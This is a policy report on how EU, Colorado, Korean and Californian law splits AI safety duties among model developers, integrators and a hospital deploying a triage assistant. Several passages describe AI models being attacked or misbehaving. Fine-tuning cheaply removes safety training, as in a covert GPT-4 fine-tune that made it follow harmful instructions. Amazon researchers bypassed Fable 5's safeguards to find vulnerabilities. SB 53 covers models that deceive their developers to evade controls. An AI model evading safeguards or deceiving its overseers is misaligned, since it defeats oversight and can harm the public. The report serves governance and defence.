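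The same difficulty arises when the developer updates the model behind the triage assistant. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system. It says the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the update. Such updates are hard to anticipate when contracts let developers change models at will.

CERRE also finds that a firm that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. A series of updates, none of them substantial on its own, could also add up to a very different product. CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic reassessment to catch this, though it would place some burden on providers. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

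### One third of the original compute

A firm that fine-tunes a model may become a model provider as well as a system provider, but the Act does not say when. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that the firm becomes a model provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that took more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

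If a modifier cannot learn or estimate the original model's training compute, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model has systemic risk. Otherwise, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose.

Suppose the developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common estimate of training compute is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The software company then fine-tunes the whole model on 100,000 triage notes of 500 tokens each. It makes three passes through the notes, for a total of 150 million tokens.

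| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of original training | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Substitute threshold, if the company cannot know or estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning on triage notes | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning uses 0.0015% of the original compute. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, the company in effect meets the criterion only if it trained on a third as many tokens as the developer did. To meet it with three passes over the data, the company would need more than two billion triage notes.

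In this example, the substitute threshold is 60 times lower than the true one, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can make its customers more likely to count as model providers. The triage company would still be far below the substitute threshold.

A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary would cover only the data it had added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission would presume that the modified one did too, and the company would also have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. That reasoning suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

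### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

The amount of compute is a poor measure of what the training changed. If the company's 150 million tokens taught the model to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse, the total would still be 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that modifiers can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its capabilities. In one study, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API so that it acted on harmful instructions. Another study found that training on harmless, commonly used data could accidentally weaken safeguards.

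Modifiers can also add capabilities with little compute. Davidson and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, studied techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, yet fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A firm can therefore change a model a great deal while using far less than a third of that compute.

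The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. The criterion is also only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but firms planning their compliance have little other guidance.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's science service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss measuring changes in behaviour directly by comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. This comparison could reveal lost safeguards if it included requests that a model ought to refuse. But it would take more work than counting operations, and a firm would know the result only after making the change.

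Under the Act, the triage company would still be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to show that the finished assistant was accurate and robust. The gap is wider outside the high-risk categories, where a firm that strips the safeguards from a model and sells it as a general writing assistant may be neither a model provider nor the provider of a high-risk system.

### Options for regulating modifiers

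Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with firms that modify other firms' models. The first is to regulate the modifying firms directly. An authority could then act against whoever made a dangerous change, and well-meaning firms would know their legal duties. But there are many such firms. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. A firm with only API access to a model may also be unable to find or repair the damage it has done.

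Governments could instead make the original developers guard against harmful modifications, for example by screening customers, monitoring fine-tuning and leaving a safety margin in their tests. Many developers already claim to do some of this. But a regulator might then have no power over the firm that made the change. A developer could even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company from doing. Developers might also respond by banning modifications outright or keeping customers' chat logs for long periods. Many possible safeguards are also impractical for open-weight models.

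The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. This avoids new compliance costs, but small firms may ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove which firm was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, requiring original developers to account for likely modifications, and monitoring whether modified models cause harm. Their caution about direct regulation fits the evidence, since they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm. They suspect this is partly because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification.

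If direct regulation proves necessary, one proposal is to limit it to firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reasons to think the risk may have become unacceptable. Those firms would have to register and show that they had not raised the risk too far or had brought it under control. This approach matches the risk more closely than a compute threshold does, but it is weaker where firms don't know what they have changed. A software company that damages safeguards by accident might have no reason to suspect it unless it were required to test the model again.

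### Two-role laws in Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI, recognises two main roles. A developer develops or intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer uses a high-risk system. In August 2025, legislators postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time to reconsider it. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to define the two roles than as a guide to firms' current duties in Colorado.

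That text defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A little fine-tuning could meet this test if it made the triage assistant less accurate for one ethnic group. Removing a model's safeguards against helping with weapons would not, because the law addresses discrimination.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also divides AI businesses into two groups, but defines them differently. One group develops and supplies AI, while the other uses supplied AI to offer products or services. The triage software company would fit the second group, although Colorado's 2024 definition would count it as a developer, alongside the firm that trained the model. A Korean hospital that only used the assistant in its own work would probably be a "user", a category outside the two business groups.

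### The case for a separate integrator role

In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues for three roles. BSA says that, much as in the triage chain, the developer knows the model, the deployer knows the setting, and the integrator knows what it changed but usually can't see the model or the setting directly. BSA wants each firm's duties to match what it knows, so that no firm has to answer for things outside its control. It compares this to privacy law, which separates the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data from those that process it on their behalf.

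The argument is strongest against laws that recognize only two roles. A rule written for the firm that trained the model might require the triage software company to describe training data it has never seen. If the rule were written for hospitals instead, it would not cover the instructions and filters that only the software company controls. The EU avoids much of this problem by separating models from systems, which gives the software company its own duties without creating a third role.

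BSA's members have an interest in narrow duties, and its proposal largely takes each firm's knowledge as given. Much of that knowledge depends on contracts and on what firms choose to ask. A developer could require customers to disclose risky uses, and an integrator could make test results a condition of purchase. If the law limited duties to what firms already knew, it would reward firms that asked fewer questions. BSA also notes that some integrators only connect a model to an application, while others fine-tune it first. A law with a separate integrator role would still need a test for when fine-tuning gives an integrator some of the developer's duties.

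## What the developer must tell and show the integrator

The software company in the triage example has to show that its assistant is safe enough for emergency patients, although another firm trained the model inside it. How well it can do this depends partly on what it learns from the developer before the assistant reaches a hospital. Suppose the developer's testers noticed that the model underrates heart attacks without chest pain. Nurses will benefit from this finding only if the testers record the problem, the developer passes the record on, the software company checks how badly the problem affects its product, and the instructions for the hospital include it.

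### The minimum on paper

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give integrators enough information to understand a general-purpose model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page reproduces the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
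- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and which software versions matter
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed for integration
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

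The list mostly covers what an engineer needs to connect the model. It doesn't require test results or known failures, so the developer has a lot of freedom in how it describes limitations. The software company will have less freedom once the high-risk rules start, because Article 13 will require it to tell the hospital how accurate the assistant is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate.

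The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act, turns the legal list into the *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes for each entry show whether it is meant for integrators, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Developers should give integrators their entries without waiting for a request, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks and states a legal basis.

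| Subject | Integrators receive | Reserved for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the developer and model, release dates, any earlier model it is based on | Evidence that a copy is authentic |
| Design | General architecture, a range for the number of parameters | Exact number of parameters, main design choices |
| Use | Licence type, acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable systems | – |
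| Integration | Input and output limits, required hardware, software and tools | – |
| Data | Types, broad sources, curation methods | Quantity, subject matter, geography, checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
| Training | – | Stages, reasons for design choices, time, computation, energy |

Two of the reserved entries would help the triage company. One records whether the training data covered healthcare, and in which languages and countries. The other gives the amount of computation used in training, which a firm needs to determine whether its own fine-tuning has passed the Commission's one-third threshold.

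Under the Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers promise to supply, on request, further information that an integrator needs to understand the model's relevant limitations or comply with the Act. They normally have 14 days to answer and may still protect trade secrets. They also promise to update the documentation when the model changes and to keep old versions for ten years. But the company has to know what to ask, because a request for error rates on cardiac cases by age group is more likely to uncover the missed heart attacks than a general question about limitations.

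### Failure modes, access and written agreements

The European Parliament and Council went further in July 2026 by amending Article 25. The amended article covers two relationships, but its most specific requirements apply to only one.

The first arises when another firm takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, as the hospital would if it put its own name on the assistant. The original provider already had to cooperate. The amendment spells out that its help must include, where relevant:

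1. technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
2. information about known limitations and failure modes
3. targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The software company would therefore have to tell the hospital about the missed heart attacks and let it test the assistant. Providers that clearly ruled out high-risk uses are still exempt.

The second relationship is ordinary supply, such as the developer selling API access to the software company. The provider of the high-risk system and its supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The article now names AI models among the things a supplier might provide, but it does not repeat the three items above. The software company seems to have a good argument that it can't assess its product without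 knowing the model's failure modes, but it would have to make that argument in a negotiation with a much larger firm.

Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. If the software company used a free program to convert temperatures and a free open-weight model to suggest urgency, it would need an agreement only for the model. This is sensible, given how much depends on the model, but awkward in practice, because anyone can download an open-weight model without contacting its developer and the article does not explain how the two would then reach an agreement. Developers of such models are also generally exempt from Annex XII unless the model has systemic risk, so the agreement may be the integrator's only legal claim to information.

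These parts of Article 25 start with the other high-risk rules, whereas Annex XII already applies.

### Why a good model can make an unsafe product

Even with complete test results for the model, the software company would still need to assess the safety of its assistant as a whole. The assistant adds instructions to the nurse's note. It might also use retrieval, an automatic search that adds documents such as the hospital's triage protocol to the model's input, or a tool that looks up a patient's medicines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that prompts, retrieval, tools and users' working habits affect a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. A model that handles every test note correctly could still go wrong if the search returns an outdated protocol or a nurse leaves out the patient's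 age.

Users can have a large effect. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some had help from a large language model (LLM), either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

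| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Bean and colleagues found that people who used a model did no better than the control group. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. An integrator therefore can't safely have a second AI system play the user instead of running trials with real users.

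The experiment shows how misleading a model's score can be when someone else has to supply the input and act on the output. Its results don't give an error rate for the triage assistant, because the models date from 2024 and the participants were members of the public, whereas a nurse knows which symptoms to report. Which score the developer reports also matters, because an urgency category is closer to the level of care than to the diagnosis, and the models were much worse at identifying the level of care, even without the participants.

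The developer can test the model, but the software company has to test the combined product with nurses, and the hospital has to try it on its own patients and shifts. This fits a principle in a voluntary standard, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and capability, or the opportunity to develop that capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. Including opportunity is important because a firm could otherwise avoid a test by never learning how to run it.

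### What developers disclose

The most systematic evidence on disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. A developer earned a point for each indicator if it disclosed enough about its subject. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the scoring may explain part of the fall, because 55 indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

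Developers scored an average of 75% on safeguards for downstream use, which include recommended protections against attacks and guidance on responsible use. They averaged 32% on risks and 25% on how people use their models. Integrators therefore get more advice about precautions than evidence about the risks those precautions are meant to reduce.

The published evidence on testing has gaps that would matter to the triage software company. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers, so the company would do better to test with hospital records that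 have never been online.

All 13 companies published a log of model changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues note that without such a protocol, integrators may struggle to make sure they are using the right version.

The index measures what companies make public, and a business customer may learn more under a confidential contract. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers directly through an app. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because firms building products on a model take on some of its risk and so demand more information. This lends some support to Tsoy's model, in which customers pay for a developer's safety work. However, four companies are a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

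Developers also have gaps in their own knowledge, which limit what they can tell integrators. IBM and Writer, two of the three highest scorers, reported that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what.

### A method from the car industry

Car parts suppliers have a similar problem. A company may design a braking chip before it knows which car will contain it, so it can't analyse the hazards of the finished vehicle. The car safety standard ISO 26262 has a method for this, under the name *safety element out of context*. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes the documents involved, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

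1. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car: the likely hazards, the conditions of use, the connections to other parts and the safety mechanisms that the car will provide.
2. It derives safety requirements from those assumptions, analyses how the part could fail, and tests whether the part meets the requirements under the assumed conditions.
3. It writes a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from a German industry association, defines this as a description of the constraints and required activities for anyone who integrates or uses the part.
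4. The carmaker compares each assumption with the real car. Where one is false, it must change the car, have the part changed, or show that the difference is harmless.

Suppose the chip's supplier assumed that the car would respond within 50 milliseconds when the chip signals a fault. If the car takes 80 milliseconds, the driver may be unprotected even though the supplier's tests were sound. Under this method, the carmaker should have caught the mismatch, because it is responsible for making sure the supplier's stated assumptions hold. The supplier is responsible for how the chip behaves under those assumptions.

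This would suit foundation models in one respect. Developers can state which uses they assumed when they tested, even though, as they reasonably object, they cannot foresee every use. The method isn't easy to apply even for cars. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), a paper for automotive engineers, examines the difficulties of applying it in a typical supply chain, from chip supplier to carmaker.

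*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools, sometimes outside the system owner's control, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. Unlike a chip, which has a limited set of inputs, a model can receive countless descriptions of the same patient from nurses, so its developer could not honestly guarantee its response to all of them. The developer's statement would have to report measured error rates for a named version, and integrators would have to stop relying on that statement when the version changed.

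### A draft for the triage assistant

The table applies the method to the triage chain. All the details are invented.

| The developer states | The software company checks | The hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| These results apply to version 4.1, which will stay available for six months after we announce a replacement. | The assistant requests version 4.1 by name. The company repeats its tests before switching. | The version in use and the date of the last tests |
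| We assume that a qualified person reviews every suggestion. | The software can't assign a category until a nurse accepts it. In trials, nurses notice and override deliberate errors. | Instructions and training for nurses, with examples of errors |
| We tested notes about adults, in English. We have no results for children. | The software blocks records of patients under 18. | A clear statement that the assistant is for adults only |
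| In 100 notes describing heart attacks without chest pain, the model rated urgency too low in 12. | The company measures the rate in its own product, then adds a rule that sends such patients to a senior nurse. | The symptoms concerned, the rule and the remaining error rate |
| Errors increase when vital signs are missing. | The software gives no suggestion until the nurse has entered them. | A fallback procedure for when a reading is unavailable |
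| Our standing instructions tell the model to avoid alarming people about their health. | The company tests whether these instructions, combined with its own, lower the urgency ratings. | Any effect that remains |
| Further training may weaken the model's safeguards and invalidate these results. | After any fine-tuning, the company repeats both the triage tests and the safeguard tests. | Notice that the company has altered the model |

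The sixth row covers a problem that neither firm could find by reading only its own instructions. The developer might not want to reveal the exact wording of its instructions, but a description of their purpose would be enough for the software company to design a test.

Some of these checks are easy, such as blocking records by age, but measuring a rare error is much harder. Suppose the software company wants to show that, with the senior-nurse rule in place, the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the unusual heart attacks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. The company would therefore need 299 representative cases without a miss to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, and one hospital may not have that many on record. This is a good reason for the developer to share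 its test notes as well as its results, and for several hospitals to pool theirs.

A developer could also misuse the statement to shed responsibility, by assuming that "the integrator will verify all outputs" and then blaming every failure on the integrator. The car method gives some protection, because the carmaker can reject a part whose assumptions no real car could meet. A small software company with few alternative suppliers may not be able to do that. Regulators or standards bodies could rule out assumptions that an integrator has no practical way to check.

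### Trade secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons for keeping some things secret. Detailing their training methods could help competitors, and Wan and colleagues observe that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. They also suggest that disclosing a model's risks could expose its developer to more claims from people harmed by the model.

Yet most of the draft statement concerns how the model behaves, and very little of it would help a rival build one. An integrator could find many of the same weaknesses by testing through the API. If the developer keeps them secret, each customer has to repeat the work, and some will miss weaknesses the developer already knew about. Under the Code, some sensitive information already goes only to authorities, which must keep it confidential. But this means an authority may know about a gap in the training data while the company building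 a medical product does not.

IBM's score of 95 in the transparency index shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the largest developers can. IBM estimated the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and companies with far more expensive models may have more to lose by disclosing as much. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most of it.

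The security objection is that attackers can use a list of weaknesses as a guide. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers can responsibly leave details of vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors and other suitable parties can see them. Developers also seem to have kept more secret about security than they needed to. Eight of the 13 developers in the index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

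Sharing information with integrators is harder than sharing it with auditors, because a popular model has thousands of integrators and AI services do little to check who they are. Sending every API customer a working method for defeating a model's safeguards would in effect publish the method. The developer could instead tell all customers that the weakness exists and how to limit it, and give the details only to auditors and customers it has vetted. Few ordinary failures need such care. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model underestimates the risk of a heart attack in tired, nauseous patients, but a triage company needs to know this before it uses the model with patients.

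## How failures are reported upstream and fixes sent downstream

Good documentation will not reveal every fault before a product is used. Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department tired and nauseous. The triage assistant suggests low urgency, the nurse accepts the suggestion, and the woman dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. Her death will make other patients safer only if the hospital connects it with the software, someone works out which firm's layer failed, the firms that can repair the fault hear about it, and the repair reaches every other hospital that uses the software. EU law sets deadlines for reporting to regulators but regulates reporting to the developer much less.

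### Who must report, and how fast

Under the amended AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters here because the assistant only made a suggestion and the nurse made the decision.

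Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty, and so do "frontier developers" under California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering firms that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Who reports | Trigger | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 26) | A serious incident | The system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately |
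| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | The national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) | A serious incident involving the model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
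| Frontier developer (SB 53) | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

The requirements in the first two rows will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028. The other two already apply. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, only requires developers to report "without undue delay". The limits in days come from the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed it has no fixed deadline.

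The Article 73 deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of the incident, but what counts as awareness is open to dispute. The Commission's draft guidance covers this question and how to judge whether the system caused the harm. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

If the assistant is a medical device, the software company would report the woman's death under medical-device law instead. Article 73 then covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination against one group of patients.

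Who receives an incident report can also depend on who built the model. In July 2026, the European Union assigned the AI Office to receive incident reports about many high-risk systems whose maker, or another firm in its group, also developed the underlying model. A developer that built a recruitment tool on its own model would report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. If another company built the same tool, that company would report to the national authority, while the developer would report any incident involving its model to the AI Office. National authorities must pass serious incidents on to the Commission, so both reports could reach it.

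### Failures that fall between the rules

None of these rules requires the hospital or the software company to tell the developer that its model may have contributed to a death. Under the Code, developers promise to look for signs of serious incidents and to give customers and others a way to report them, but using it is voluntary. The developer's ten days might therefore never begin. The written agreement that Article 25 will require covers the help a supplier gives the system's provider, but not reports from the provider to the supplier. The software company could promise in the same contract to report failures, and a developer that wants to know about them should ask for this.

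The woman's death would also fall outside SB 53, even if the model came from a frontier developer. That law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
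- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

An ordinary error in a medical product is none of these. If the model is not classified as having systemic risk under the AI Act, its developer has no duty to report incidents under Article 55 either.

The European Union's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start also covers incident reporting, which creates another gap. A thorough repair to one of these systems could end its exemption.

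Rare errors are easy to miss even when every firm obeys the law. Suppose 50 hospitals each see ten heart attacks without chest pain a year, and the assistant underrates the urgency of one in ten. Each hospital sees one mistake a year and may blame it on a busy night. The software company would see all 50 only if hospitals also reported the cases where a nurse caught the error or the patient recovered. Those near misses don't count as serious incidents, although a hospital with reason to think the assistant presents a serious risk must report that risk even if no one has been hurt.

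Firms may also prefer not to look for failures. Reed and colleagues note that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself that it may have to act on. For example, a bank that finds bias through monitoring required by its financial regulator could also face liability under the AI Act and data-protection law. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with firms that report promptly. The UK's data-protection regulator already says it takes self-reporting into account.

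### Finding the faulty layer

An investigator would need records from all three organizations to learn why the assistant suggested low urgency. The hospital knows what the nurse typed, what she did with the suggestion, and what happened to the patient. The software company can record the answer it received and the complete request it sent, including its own instructions and any documents it added. Only the developer can record its hidden standing instructions, the exact version of the model, and whether a safety filter intervened.

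The firms could then narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. The hospital checks whether the nurse's note left out something important.
2. The software company sends the original request to the same version of the model again.
3. It repeats the request without its own instructions and added documents.
4. The developer repeats it without its standing instructions, and then on the previous version of the model.

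Reed and colleagues describe a generative model's exact response as unpredictable and irreproducible, so each test needs many repetitions. If the model answers "low urgency" in 120 of 200 attempts with the complete request, but in only 10 of 200 without the software company's instructions, those instructions are probably part of the cause. If removing either firm's instructions alone solves the problem, the fault lies in their combination. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for these tests because, as Reed and colleagues note, its explanation may be plausible but unrelated to how it reached the answer.

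The Act's rules on logs don't guarantee that this investigation will have the records it needs. System providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. When a product calls a model on the developer's servers, the developer controls some of the most useful records, and the Act doesn't require it to keep them for the hospital.

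How long a developer keeps prompts and outputs can vary even within one product, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several developers. When GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect harmful use. Anthropic kept nothing from the other Claude models in Copilot. Business customers had to turn on Fable 5 themselves, which counted as acknowledging the retention. If a triage product had the same terms and a hospital took five weeks to connect a death with the software, the developer would already have deleted its copy of the prompts and outputs.

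### Privacy limits on sharing logs

Keeping triage logs for longer increases the risk to patients' privacy, because the logs contain some of the most sensitive data people have. Under EU data-protection law, the hospital generally decides why and how to use patients' data, and its suppliers may process the data only for those purposes, so the developer can't keep every triage note in case it helps improve the model. The firms need a legal basis for sharing each record, and should share no more than the investigation requires.

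The limits are stricter for data that could reveal bias. Article 4a, added by the European Union's July amendments, lets firms process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. But they may not send that data to other parties or give them access to it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The software company could discover that the assistant underrates heart attacks in one ethnic group but not be allowed to send the developer the records that prove it.

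It could still send the error rates, along with invented notes that trigger the same mistake. For most faults, this would give the developer enough to reproduce the problem. Each request could also carry a random reference number that all three firms store. The hospital would keep the patient's name to itself, and the developer could find its part of the record without learning who the patient was.

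In a serious case, a regulator may need the original records. The AI Office can order firms to keep data and documents for the systems it supervises. A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. A regulator can't use either power to recover a log that the developer deleted after 30 days.

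### Repairs that arrive without a choice

Hosting a model lets its developer repair it for every customer at once, but the same update can damage products that worked well before. A software company can protect itself by using a version of the model that doesn't change, if the developer offers one. It then has until the developer retires that version to test the replacement, after which it must switch whether or not the replacement suits its product.

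Developers often run separate classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and can change them while the model version stays the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked one hacking-related technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. When a request was blocked, Fable 5 notified the user and sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

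A product that requested Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from Opus 4.8. This may be a minor nuisance for a coding assistant, but a triage company would need to test both models and record which one answered. Some users reported that Fable 5 performed worse in the days after its return, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. These reports don't establish that the model had changed, and customers would have no good way to find out without their own tests from before and after.

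Some safeguard changes are too urgent for a long notice period. A developer that discovers a way to make its model help with cyberattacks shouldn't delay the fix for six months while a triage company retests. But the developer could immediately tell customers what kinds of request the change affects and, where the danger permits, apply the change to the riskiest uses first.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

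In the same episode, an upstream firm stopped a model altogether. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Their report reached the US government.

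At 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. GitHub lost access to Fable 5 the same day, but its other Claude models were unaffected.

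The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Access through Anthropic's own services returned the next day, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. The integrators had done nothing wrong, yet they were without the model for at least 19 days.

The order concerned foreign nationals and the fear was of hacking, but Anthropic could not tell American users from others. It therefore could not limit the stop, and it also cut off customers with no connection to hacking. This is another example of the accountability horizon. Integrators could respond by collecting more information about their users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. For a hospital, such controls would mean collecting data unrelated to patient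 safety.

It is doubtful that the stop prevented any harm. Anthropic had an interest in saying the danger was small, but it gave specific test results. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score bypasses on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. A shared scale could help firms and governments match their response to the danger, but this one wouldn't cover other kinds of failure, such as a missed heart attack.

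The disruption was probably milder than a similar stop would be in medicine, because the model had been available for only three days and programmers could choose another from a menu. A hospital can't safely replace a triage model that way, because the software company would first need to test the substitute with the same instructions and senior-nurse rule. The company should do this before an emergency, preferably with a model from a different developer, and the hospital should make sure its nurses can still triage without software.

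### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power Anthropic used in June. The developer can remove its own download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete existing copies or find out who is running them. In return, the downstream firm gets a model that changes only when the firm chooses. The firm can keep complete logs on its own computers, and investigators can rerun the exact version years later. But fixes aren't applied automatically, so someone has to learn of the fault and install the corrected version.

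Duties can still apply at three points, starting with release. The developer can test the model before publishing it, including after attempts to remove its safeguards, because it can't fully withdraw the model later. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still test it and report incidents. The developer could also keep a public list of known faults and let operators subscribe to warnings, as software makers do for security flaws.

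A site that hosts models for download can remove a dangerous version, attach a warning and notify registered users. A cloud company that runs the model for customers can also keep logs and switch the model off. The AI Act requires distributors of high-risk *systems* to act on risks, but this doesn't clearly cover a site that distributes a *model* on its own.

When the model is open-weight, the triage company still has its duties as provider of the system, and the hospital still has its duties as deployer. The company also takes over jobs that the developer would do if it hosted the model, such as keeping the model secure and watching for new warnings.

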